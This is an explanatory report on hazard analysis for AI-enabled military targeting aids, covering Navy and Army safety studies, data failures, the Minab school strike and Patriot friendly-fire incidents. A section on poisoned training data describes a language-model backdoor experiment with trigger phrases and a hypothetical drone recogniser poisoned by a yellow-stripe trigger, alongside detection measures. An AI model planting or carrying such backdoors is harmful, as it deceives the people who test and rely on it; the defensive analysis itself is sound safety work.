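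The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A single picture of a truck may execute nearly every line of it, so testers could reach full code coverage without ever showing the aid an ambulance. What the aid has learned about ambulances is in its parameters, which reviewers cannot read as rules. Testers also cannot try every possible input, because even for grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,400 digits.

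Code review can still catch an error in the software that shrinks each picture before it reaches the network, or one that swaps two map coordinates. But a team that spends most of its safety budget on reading the network's code will learn little about the network.

### What the Navy found

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes research for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of Navy weapons. It uses an invented mission in which two robots walk through a town and deliver hazardous packages to one person, whom a neural network recognises by the side of the face. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The scenario resembles a weapon searching for its target, and the designs drew on real Navy research.

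Their most encouraging finding was that functional hazard analysis had no gaps when they used it to decide which functions were safety-significant. Severity and control category depend on what a function does, so it made no difference whether the function used machine learning. Besides mistaken identity, the analysis covered timing, which was also a safety-critical function because if a robot arrives late, the recipient may already have left and the robot could hand its package to a bystander.

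At the next stage, any function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap and falls into category 1 or 2 needs code-level analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that this analysis would probably be impossible for machine learning, leaving "a considerable gap in software safety". They recommended adding three columns to the hazard analysis. Developers would record whether the function relies on approximations or on a sample of possible data, explain why ordinary code could not do the job, and justify any autonomy by saying why a person or conventional device could not check the result. Three further recommendations cover the more detailed analysis of each subsystem, including questions about corrupted inputs and how well the training data represents real use.

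Asking whether the function needs machine learning at all seems the most useful of these, since it is a way of designing out the hazard. The study is weaker evidence that the rest of the method works, because the robots were fictional and the team was still building the software. Its detailed example was also a simple statistical classifier with 17 inputs and five possible answers, which is far easier to inspect than the network that recognises faces. Nagy later went further towards a substitute for code analysis in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022), which sets out an AI level of rigour with 14 tasks across five stages.

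Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, propose reducing the function's autonomy as another way around the gap. Analysts list each task, rate how well the person and the machine can perform it, and ask whether each can observe, predict and direct the other. For the robots, this analysis led to a screen on which a user can check the recipient, abort the delivery, or switch from machine learning to a conventional method. With a person involved, the function becomes less critical and no longer needs a code check, which Nagy and Miller say "resolves the evaluation conundrum".

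Adding a human check can put a function in a lower category without reducing the risk. The risk falls if the person has a separate view of the recipient and enough time to use it. If the person only approves what the network has found, the function gets less scrutiny while its errors continue. A program that claims a lower category because of a human check should have to show in a trial how many of the network's errors people catch.

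### The Naval Postgraduate School's air-defence study

Five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School used trees of failure modes to analyse software that would help crews defend against aircraft and missiles. Their paper, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), covers three scenarios. In one, a crew distrusts the software's advice during a nuclear missile attack. In another, a warship's software fails to recognise a small hostile drone swarm as a threat because it has encountered many harmless ones. In the third, software at a regional headquarters assigns a base to deal with enemy bombers while the base's own software prioritises incoming cruise missiles.

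The summary tables contain 29 failure modes, such as outdated instructions, meaningless patterns in the training data and late recommendations. The study is useful because it gives as much weight to missed threats as to false alarms. An analysis that covered only wrongful strikes would have left out the warship's hazard. The conflict between the headquarters and the base is also a useful finding, because each program might work perfectly when tested alone.

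The remedies are less convincing. The students list "programming" as the remedy for 17 of the 29 failure modes, including the crew's mistrust of the software, but an engineer cannot verify a remedy that vague. They took their risk method from a federal cybersecurity framework, so many of their other remedies are security measures such as encryption, backups and staff vetting.

### The Army's use of STPA

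In a case closer to a real program, the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command applied STPA to plans for the next generation of Army aircraft and the drones they would launch in flight. Mutuel reports that the work revealed missing interfaces, the points where people or machines must exchange information, and produced test cases that involved several engineering disciplines. Such a test might catch a hazard like the one in the bus scenario, because it involves the tracker, the video link and the operator together.

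Mutuel recommends STPA partly because it lets the separate teams that normally handle safety, cybersecurity and human factors work on one analysis. She says it needs a trained facilitator and people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training. That is a lot to ask of a small program office. The briefing does not give the number of missing interfaces or say whether another method would have found them. In February 2024, the Army cancelled one of the aircraft involved. The briefing concludes that such methods "carve an avenue but not a complete solution".

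Research outside the armed forces also suggests that STPA can be applied to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes trials of STPA on a simple statistical model, a system that learned by trial and reward, and models that generate text or other content. The steps worked "albeit with a few adaptations". The trials show that analysts can complete an STPA of such systems, but not that they will find the important hazards. None of the three military studies ran two methods on the same learned system and counted what each missed, so the case for STPA over the older methods rests mainly on reasoning.

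Using any of these methods may matter more than which one developers choose. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, find that developers of machine learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, and suggest using language models to help. A language model could quickly draft a list of unsafe control actions for the drone, but someone who knows the system would still have to notice that the aid labels each box only once.

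### Hazards that nobody lists

All four methods depend on the imagination of the team doing the analysis. Checklists help. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 causes of AI failure by 15 weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations for the Navy to assess, though their table lists only 13 functions, which would make 403. The bus scenario is not on their list because it needs a tree, a delayed picture and a label that the aid never refreshes, all at the same time. Adding just the pairs of the 403 combinations would give the team about 81,000 more cases, far too many to discuss one by one.

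A program can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The standard estimate for the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different hazards, so about five may remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams think alike. For example, Nagy and Miller and the Postgraduate School students all drew on the same published list of AI failures, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they had missed little.

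### Guessed probabilities

Probability is the weakest part of a hazard analysis for learned software. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities tell analysts that they need not assign a probability to a software cause, although the mishap still needs one. This makes some sense for hand-written code, where a given input either triggers a flaw or doesn't. Testers can measure how often a learned component errs, but that rate applies only to the mix of pictures they tested it on.

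An accuracy figure is easy to misuse on its own, so the hazard analysis also needs the proportions of targets and similar-looking objects expected in the area of use. Nagy and Miller imagine a recogniser that is right 90% of the time and may confuse a missile launcher with a church steeple or a hospital tower. They treat this as a 10% likelihood of picking a church or hospital as the target, but the likelihood depends on how many of each the recogniser sees. If it looks at 10 launchers and 990 churches and hospitals, and gets 90% of each right, it will correctly label 9 launchers and wrongly label 99 buildings as launchers, so 92% of its proposed targets will be churches or hospitals. With 990 launchers and 10 buildings, the figure would be about 0.1%.

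Analysts guess at probabilities when they have no measurements. Cruz and colleagues call the probability of their third scenario low in one passage and medium-high in another, while rating the consequences as severe. It would be more honest to give a range and record where it came from. If the range spans more than one risk level in the matrix, as it did for the bus, the program should use the higher rating until it has better data.

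### Models with no fixed function

Functional hazard analysis is harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as language models, than to recognition software. The method begins with a list of functions, and a model that answers typed questions has as many functions as its users can think of. Suppose the drone's developer replaces the aid with a model that describes the scene in words. The team analyses the function "describe the vehicles in this picture", but an operator later asks which vehicle to strike first. The model answers, although no one has analysed or tested it for that use.

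STPA works better here because it starts from the losses and the commands that could cause them. The model's output can only contribute to a strike if someone accepts a target, approves it and fires. Analysts can study those actions without predicting every sentence the model might write. They still have to consider how a confident but wrong sentence might lead an operator to accept a bus as a target, and the number of possible wrong sentences is unlimited.

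A practical solution is to give the model a fixed function. The developer could remove the text box, accept only pictures from the drone's camera, and allow only a short list of labels as output. The model would lose much of its general appeal, but the team could analyse what remained. If commanders want to keep the text box, the hazard log should list the questions the team has analysed, and the system should block requests to choose or rank targets until the team has analysed those too. A model that can also use other software needs stricter limits, because each new tool gives it another way to act. If the developer lets it move the camera or send a target straight to the commander, the team has to redraw the control loop before anyone flies the drone.

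## How data failures become hazards

A functional hazard analysis can establish that a wrong label from the drone's recognition aid could kill someone, but it can't show when the aid will produce one. To find that out, analysts have to examine the data: the pictures developers used to train and test the aid, the video it receives in flight, and the records planners use to look up what is at each location.

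*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. War makes such data hard to collect, so Holland Michel expects failures that are inevitable but can't be predicted in detail. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the four most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use.

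That list now needs extending, because Holland Michel concentrated on what a weapon's sensors collect in battle. Armed forces have since come to rely on language models trained on text from the internet, and on decision-support software that draws on databases compiled years ago. Errors can enter the training text and the databases long before anyone switches on a sensor, and a system's own outputs can later return to it as data.

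### Gathering the pictures

Developers train a recogniser on the pictures they can get. Armed forces may have a lot of overhead drone footage, for example, but very little of any other kind because nobody needed it on the battlefield. A recogniser trained on this footage may learn what launchers look like from above in the desert where the last war was fought, and do badly elsewhere. It may also learn an irrelevant cue. If every picture of a launcher comes from a test range with a gravel surface, the recogniser may treat gravel as part of a launcher.

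Analysts can find many of these gaps by dividing the operating envelope by vehicle type, season, time of day and camera angle, then counting the pictures in each combination. Combinations with no pictures are easy to spot, but results based on only a few pictures can be misleading. If the aid correctly labels all 20 pictures of ambulances in snow, its true error rate there could still be as high as 14%.

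The usual remedy is to collect more pictures. Simulated pictures can help if they reproduce the details that matter, but the simulator's designers may not know which those are. When neither is possible, the program can narrow the operating envelope, for example by switching off the aid's labels in snow.

### Labelling them

People then label the pictures, often without any way to check their answers, because they can't inspect enemy vehicles up close. They may also use different definitions. If one labeller calls an empty launcher a launcher and another calls it a truck, the aid will learn a muddled mix of the two definitions.

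Simple agreement rates make the labeling of rare objects look more consistent than it is. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 pictures and agree on 960. In 930 of those, neither saw a launcher. At least one of them saw a launcher in the remaining 70 pictures, and they agreed on only 30 of these. Analysts should therefore measure agreement separately for launchers and for each kind of protected vehicle.

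A mistake that all the labellers share is harder to find. If their written instructions are to mark every covered eight-wheeled vehicle as a launcher, the aid will learn to propose supply trucks, including some that carry relief food. Those proposals will count as correct on a test set labelled from the same instructions. To catch the mistake, analysts need better evidence for at least a sample of the pictures, such as photographs from the ground or known vehicle identities from an exercise. Clearer instructions and an "uncertain" label reduce the problem.

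### Testing on familiar pictures

A drone camera may record 30 frames a second, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. If developers shuffle 10,000 frames from 40 flights and set aside a fifth of them as a test set, nearly every test frame will have a close match in the training data, often of the same vehicle in the same field. The trained system might score 98% on this test but 85% on new flights.

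Analysts can detect the overlap by searching for near-duplicates, or by comparing the aid's scores on shuffled frames and on whole flights kept out of training. The remedy is to divide the data by flight, place and date before training. Developers should also have limited access to the test set, because they could otherwise adjust the aid after each attempt until it passes.

Overlap also undermines the statistics, because 3,000 clean frames from eight flights are closer to eight trials than to 3,000.

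### Poor or missing video

In flight, dust can cover the lens, the light can fade, and a weak radio link can drop frames. Software may keep running when part of its input is missing. Some video software repeats the last good frame, so an aid that labels objects in the video could still be correctly labelling a launcher in that frame ten seconds after the launcher drove away.

Engineers can look for this hazard by blurring good video, darkening it and removing frames in steps, and recording how the aid's errors increase. The most dangerous range is where the picture is bad enough to mislead the aid but still looks normal to the operator. A separate monitor can check each frame's time stamp, brightness and sharpness, and withhold labels when any of these falls outside a set limit. The monitor can be ordinary code, which engineers know how to verify. A crew without labels may miss a launcher,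 so the hazard log should also cover that outcome.

### A change of terrain

Even a perfect picture can mislead the aid if it shows something unlike the training data. Suppose the drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. On the farmland where developers tested it, the aid detects 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of other vehicles. The unit then moves to a forest, where detection falls to 70% and false alarms rise to 5%. On average, the results would be:

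| Per 1,000 vehicles | Farmland | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected, out of 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| False alarms, out of 990 other vehicles | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 32% | 12% |
| Average accuracy | 98.0% | 94.8% |

About one in three alerts is correct on farmland, compared with about one in eight in the forest. Average accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the aid labels correctly, falls by only about three points because nearly all the vehicles are harmless and the aid still raises no alert for most of them. A program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but would miss every launcher.

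A short rule gives the same result. Before an alert, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. On farmland that is 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, so the odds become 47.5 to 99, about one right alert for every two wrong ones. In the forest the multiplier is only 14, which gives about one right alert for every seven wrong ones. Engineers can also use the rule to work out what false alarm rate they need. If commanders want at least half the alerts on farmland to be right, the multiplier must reach 99, so with 95% detection the false alarm rate must fall to just below 1%.

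A test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles makes the aid look even better. In the forest, the aid would find 350 of 500 launchers and raise 25 false alarms, so 93% of its alerts in the test would be right, compared with 12% in use. Developers often balance their data this way to get enough examples of launchers, which are rare among the vehicles a crew meets.

The share of alerts that are correct also falls if the enemy withdraws most of its launchers. With 1 launcher per 1,000 vehicles, only about 1 in 22 alerts on farmland will be correct.

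These figures change the hazard analysis. The drone's fault tree assumed that only 1 proposal in 100 was a civilian vehicle. If all the vehicles other than launchers are civilian, 68 proposals in 100 are wrong even on farmland. If the operator and the commander still each miss one error in ten, the chance of a wrongful strike is about 1 in 150 per proposal, and the risk rises from Serious to High. Moving from farmland to the forest raises the expected number of wrongful strikes from one per 5,000 vehicles to one per 2,000.

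To detect such a shift before fielding, testers need results for each kind of terrain, with detection and false alarms reported separately. If nine-tenths of the vehicles were on farmland and the rest in forest, the combined accuracy would be 97.6%, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem in forest. After fielding, crews may not notice the change unless someone monitors the aid. Retraining on forest pictures could correct this, but testers would then have to repeat the farmland trials because of "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier learning. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) lists it among AI's basic weaknesses.

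### The Air Force's overconfident detector

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, told reporters about an experimental target-recognition program that had failed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile, but its performance collapsed after a subtle change in viewing angle. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes Simpson as saying that the program was right only 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. He blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data".

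Many recognisers attach a confidence score to each label. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90% will be right. For this detector, about 25 were. Most of the wrong labels would presumably have passed even if a program office had tried to make the detector safer by discarding every label with a score under 80%. Analysts can check calibration by grouping labels with similar scores and counting how many are right. They have to do this for each sensor and viewing angle, because scores that are reliable for one may be worthless for another.

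The case is good evidence that this kind of failure happens, but a poor guide to how often. It rests on one general's remarks, which do not include the number of pictures or the exact definition of a right answer. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", though Defense One's original report describes a test.

### Maven in the snow

Project Maven's recognition software also seems to have done worse in unfamiliar conditions. The 2024 Bloomberg report that compared Maven's 60% with human analysts' 84% put the software's recognition rate in snow at about 30%. The Kyiv Independent relays Bloomberg's view that the technology was improving but had a long way to go. It also notes that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave the Americans their first chance to try the system in a conventional ground war.

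Snow could cause the drop in two ways. It changes how vehicles and their surroundings look, so a recogniser trained mostly on pictures from warmer places may fail even on a sharp winter photograph. Falling snow also blurs the view and reduces contrast. If that is the cause, another kind of sensor may help more than additional training pictures. Testers could distinguish the two by showing the software clear winter pictures taken after snowfall. The public reporting does not include such a comparison, and the figure is more than two years old.

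### The school at Minab

Outdated records can cause the same kind of hazard even when no learned component is at fault. On the first day of the Iran campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have put the death toll at 175 or more.

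The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite pictures and found that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Later changes included three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military in the target data it gave Central Command, whose officers used the data to set the missiles' coordinates.

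Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. People reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the main record. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the military had received repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that bypassing those warnings contributed directly to the strike.

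AI's role in the strike is unproven. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI among the contributing causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* explains that officials meant some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

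These accounts are compatible if the software played no part in creating the error but people wrongly assumed that it would catch one. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. All of this reporting rests mainly on unnamed officials. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its report, and sources said that it planned to wait until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

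Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software designed to compare old and new images of every target. But Albergotti also reports that reviewers normally request such a comparison only after noticing something odd, and that it is unclear whether anyone did here. Maven could not have used the analyst's note unless somebody had connected it to the system containing the note.

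Outdated target data were also a hazard before AI targeting. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), relying partly on outdated maps, mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much to do.

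An analyst can look for this hazard without knowing which record is wrong. If 2% of the records on a list are out of date, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each record should show when somebody last compared it with a picture of the site, not when somebody last opened the file. The system could then be set not to propose any site whose last comparison was too long ago.

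If checking a target takes ten minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 preplanned targets in a little over eight hours. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could pick out suspicious records for people to examine. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it.

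### Outputs that return as data

A program can also damage its own data. Suppose the drone's developer saves the picture from every proposal that an operator accepts, labels it "launcher", and uses it to train the next version. In the forest, the aid produces about 7 correct proposals and 50 wrong ones for every 1,000 vehicles. If operators accept all the correct proposals and reject four in five of the wrong ones, they will still accept about 10 wrong ones, so nearly 60% of the new "launcher" pictures will show something else. The new data will also leave out the three launchers that the aid missed, so the next version may miss similar ones.

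Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between systems can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely with machine learning. For example, one drone might mislabel a bus as a launcher and put it on a shared map. A second drone's software then reads the map and raises its own confidence that the bus is a launcher, so the commander sees what look like two independent reports.

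Analysts can find such loops by tracing each label and report to its origin. If two reports lead back to the same picture, they count as one. People should also label a random sample of the video, including stretches where the aid proposed nothing, since only that sample will show what the aid missed. The developer can prevent most of the damage by keeping the system's outputs out of the training data until someone confirms them from another source.

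### Poisoned training data

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on data poisoning. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

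In the drone example, the attacker might work for a company that labels pictures. They could add a few hundred pictures of launchers with a yellow stripe on the cab and label each one "farm truck". If the poisoning works, the aid will ignore any launcher with that stripe. Ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw, because none of the test pictures has the stripe.

Analysts have to look for poisoning in the training data and their history. They can check who added each file, have a second person label a sample from every supplier, and look for groups of similar pictures with surprising labels. They can also train a second version of the model without a given supplier's pictures and look for cases where the two versions disagree. Access controls and a digital fingerprint for each file reduce the danger. The fingerprint changes if anyone edits the file, but it doesn't protect against a file that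 was already bad when it arrived.

### False scenes and signals

Spoofing changes what the sensors receive and leaves the training data alone. An enemy can build decoy launchers out of wood, or paint a pattern on a real launcher that makes the aid label it as a truck. In 2021, OpenAI reported that one of its image models identified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a note with the word "iPod" on it. A false navigation signal could be worse than a false picture. If it shifts the drone's calculated position by 400 metres, a lock that prevents fire into protected areas will block fire into the wrong area, even though the lock works and its map is correct.

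Engineers can test for vulnerability to deception by staging decoys and sending false signals on a test range, and by checking whether the system detects when two sources disagree. For instance, a drone's position from satellite navigation should match the positions estimated from its motion sensors and from landmarks in its video. Scott-Hayward recommends adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately misleading examples to the training data. This helps most against tricks that resemble those examples, so an enemy can still devise a different one that works.

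### Can engineers list these failures in advance?

The failures that have become public seem to have been at least partly foreseeable, although UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Anyone planning to use a missile detector at a new angle could have asked how it performed at that angle. The arrival of winter was predictable. An analyst recorded the change at Minab about seven years before the strike.

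Holland Michel is right about individual failures. Before the war, a team writing a hazard log for Central Command could hardly have named the school unless someone had passed on the 2019 note. But the team could have written "the record of a building may be years out of date", rated the consequence Catastrophic, and required a recent picture before any strike, which protects a school even if nobody has thought of that particular one.

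Combinations of data failures are harder to foresee, but a team can start with pairs. The nine kinds of failure described here form 36 pairs, which the team could discuss in a day or two. One pair is a false navigation signal and an outdated map of protected sites. Another is poor video and an unrepresentative training sample, since the developers may have removed every blurred picture before training. The review will be incomplete, and an enemy will look for what the team missed.

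A written list also makes it easier to hold people accountable. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they could not specifically have anticipated, even though everyone knows that autonomous systems fail. An official who has signed a log entry about outdated building records would find it hard to claim that a later error of the same kind was unforeseen.

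### What a data record should contain

None of these checks is possible if nobody knows where the data came from. The Department of Defense's definition of software already includes data, so a program could treat a record of each dataset as part of the software's safety evidence. For the recognition aid, the record might look like this:

| What the developer records | Example | What an analyst could learn |
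|---|---|---|
| Place, date, sensor and viewing angle | 40 flights over two farming districts, June to August | The data include no snow or forest |
| Who labelled the pictures, with what guide, and how often they agreed | Two people; agreed on 30 of 70 possible launchers | The definition of a launcher is unclear |
| How the data were divided | 32 flights for training and 8 for testing, but the same villages in both | The test may be too easy |
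| Origin of each label | 4% come from proposals that operators accepted | The aid may be learning from its own mistakes |
| Who could add or change files | One contractor and two labelling companies | Whose files to check for tampering |
| Age of maps and site records | Protected sites last compared with pictures in March 2024 | New clinics may be missing |
| Results for each condition, with numbers of vehicles | Ambulances at dusk: 20 shown, none mislabelled | The sample is too small to rely on |

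Requirements should limit the aid's use according to what the record shows, or developers may fill it in and change nothing. A requirement might read: "The aid shall give no labels in any condition for which the developer has tested fewer than 300 independent vehicles of each protected type." If tests on 300 vehicles of one type produced no dangerous errors, that would suggest an error rate below about 1% for that type. The developer should also have to update the record whenever the data change, because a record of last year's training pictures is little help in judging this month's model.

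Such records cost money, and some of their contents would be classified. A small program could reasonably start with records for the vehicles and buildings that might be destroyed if they were mislabeled. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina looks to civilian data governance for lessons that military programs could use, so they should not have to invent every procedure themselves.

Commercial language models are the hardest case, because their developers seldom disclose the full contents of the training data and the buyer may have only 30 days before deployment. A program office cannot document undisclosed data, but it can keep a full record of its own test data and of every database the model reads in use. If neither the supplier nor the tests can show how the model handles a certain kind of site or vehicle, the office can keep the model out of decisions about striking it.

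## Misuse, over-reliance and interference by an adversary

Even with good data, the drone with the recognition aid could kill the wrong people if its crew used it where nobody had tested it, or if an enemy took it over. The hazard analysis must therefore cover people as well as components. It helps to separate four problems, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Problem | What an analyst might write | Design measure | Rule or training |
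|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the operating envelope | A crew flies over a city, though developers tested the aid only over farmland, and it labels a delivery van "launcher" | The aid withholds labels outside the tested area | A named officer must approve each new use |
| Over-reliance | The operator accepts a wrong label without studying the vehicle | The operator sees the video before the label | Exercises include wrong labels |
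| Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | An operator invents a report so that the commander approves a strike on a civilian | The commander sees the original evidence, and nobody can edit the log | Military law, vetting and supervision |
| Enemy interference or capture | An enemy takes over the radio link and sends the drone a false target | The drone rejects commands without a valid digital signature | Crews practise losing the link |

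Enemy interference also includes poisoned training data and false signals, which need no access to the controls.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests a way to find such entries. For each point where a person and an AI exchange information, analysts ask whether the person might use, misuse, abuse or disuse the output. In the paper's invented example, an AI recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller cannot understand in time. The controller might accept it anyway, or learn to ignore the AI. For the drone, the log should therefore also cover a crew that stops looking at the labels and misses a real launcher.

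### Use outside the operating envelope

Crews often have sensible reasons to use a system in a new way. Their unit may move, or they may notice that a vehicle detector also seems to find boats. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that officials should accredit AI models for specific uses, not as generally safe for government. Under that rule, approval to summarise reports would not cover choosing targets.

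Someone must also notice when the use changes. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for American defence programs, includes monitoring for new uses and misuse. The drone's software could record where and when the aid gave each label, and an analyst could compare those records every week with the conditions in which the aid was tested.

Blocking all use of the system outside its operating envelope may be too strict, since a crew under attack might have no better tool. The developer could allow an override that displays a warning and records each use. If crews use the override every day, the original requirement was probably wrong, and the program should test the new use before anyone punishes the crews.

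### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The clearest evidence on over-reliance comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot classified aircraft and missiles by programmed criteria rather than machine learning, but its crews also had to judge when to trust the computer's output. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

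The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry, which can be put in this order:

1. The Tornado's identification system, which should answer automatically when a friendly radar queries it, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The likeliest cause was a power failure.
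2. As the aircraft descended, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
3. The Patriot battery sent an encrypted query and got no answer. It had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
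4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, and killed both airmen.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but either leaves little time for a second opinion.

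John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, describes the next one in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

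The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement may have been very weak evidence of a missile. Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft, so several crews could have been seeing the same error.

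The standby rule was a safety measure that created a new hazard, because an order to ready the launchers was now also an order to fire. Analysts could have found this hazard by asking when an order to prepare would be unsafe. One design remedy would have been to require a separate command to fire once the launchers were ready.

### Rare missiles and many friendly aircraft

A Defense Science Board (2005) task force found three shortfalls. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

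Patriot fired on only about one flight in 20,500, which sounds very safe. But those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the mistakes would have made up about 0.2%, and trusting the computer would have been much easier to defend. (Ding's figure of 25% includes a third incident, in which an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.)

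Taking control away from the computer can also weaken a defence. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine enemy missiles stopped and probably the ninth too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission. Hawley thinks getting permission often took too long to stop ballistic missiles and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

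### Were the operators to blame?

An Army general worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation", and there was plenty of evidence that they were poorly prepared. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said some of the skills officers needed to track nearby aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, Army investigators also criticised training that relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

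But Hawley traces these weaknesses to much earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the crews' training never covered this. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, so it relied on them as a hazard mitigation without testing whether they could do this.

Ding thinks the way the Army bought the software mattered even more. Developers wrote the requirements, built the system and brought in operators near the end, when changes were expensive. He doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information for overruling the computer.

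The task force's main solution, more operator control, therefore seems incomplete. The British finding about delay suggests that a more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but narrower criteria for identifying missiles might also have saved it, without requiring anyone to judge within a minute whether the computer was wrong. Better software was not enough either, since Hawley's team still found friendly-fire incidents "all-too-frequent" and training inadequate in a later test of upgraded Patriot software.

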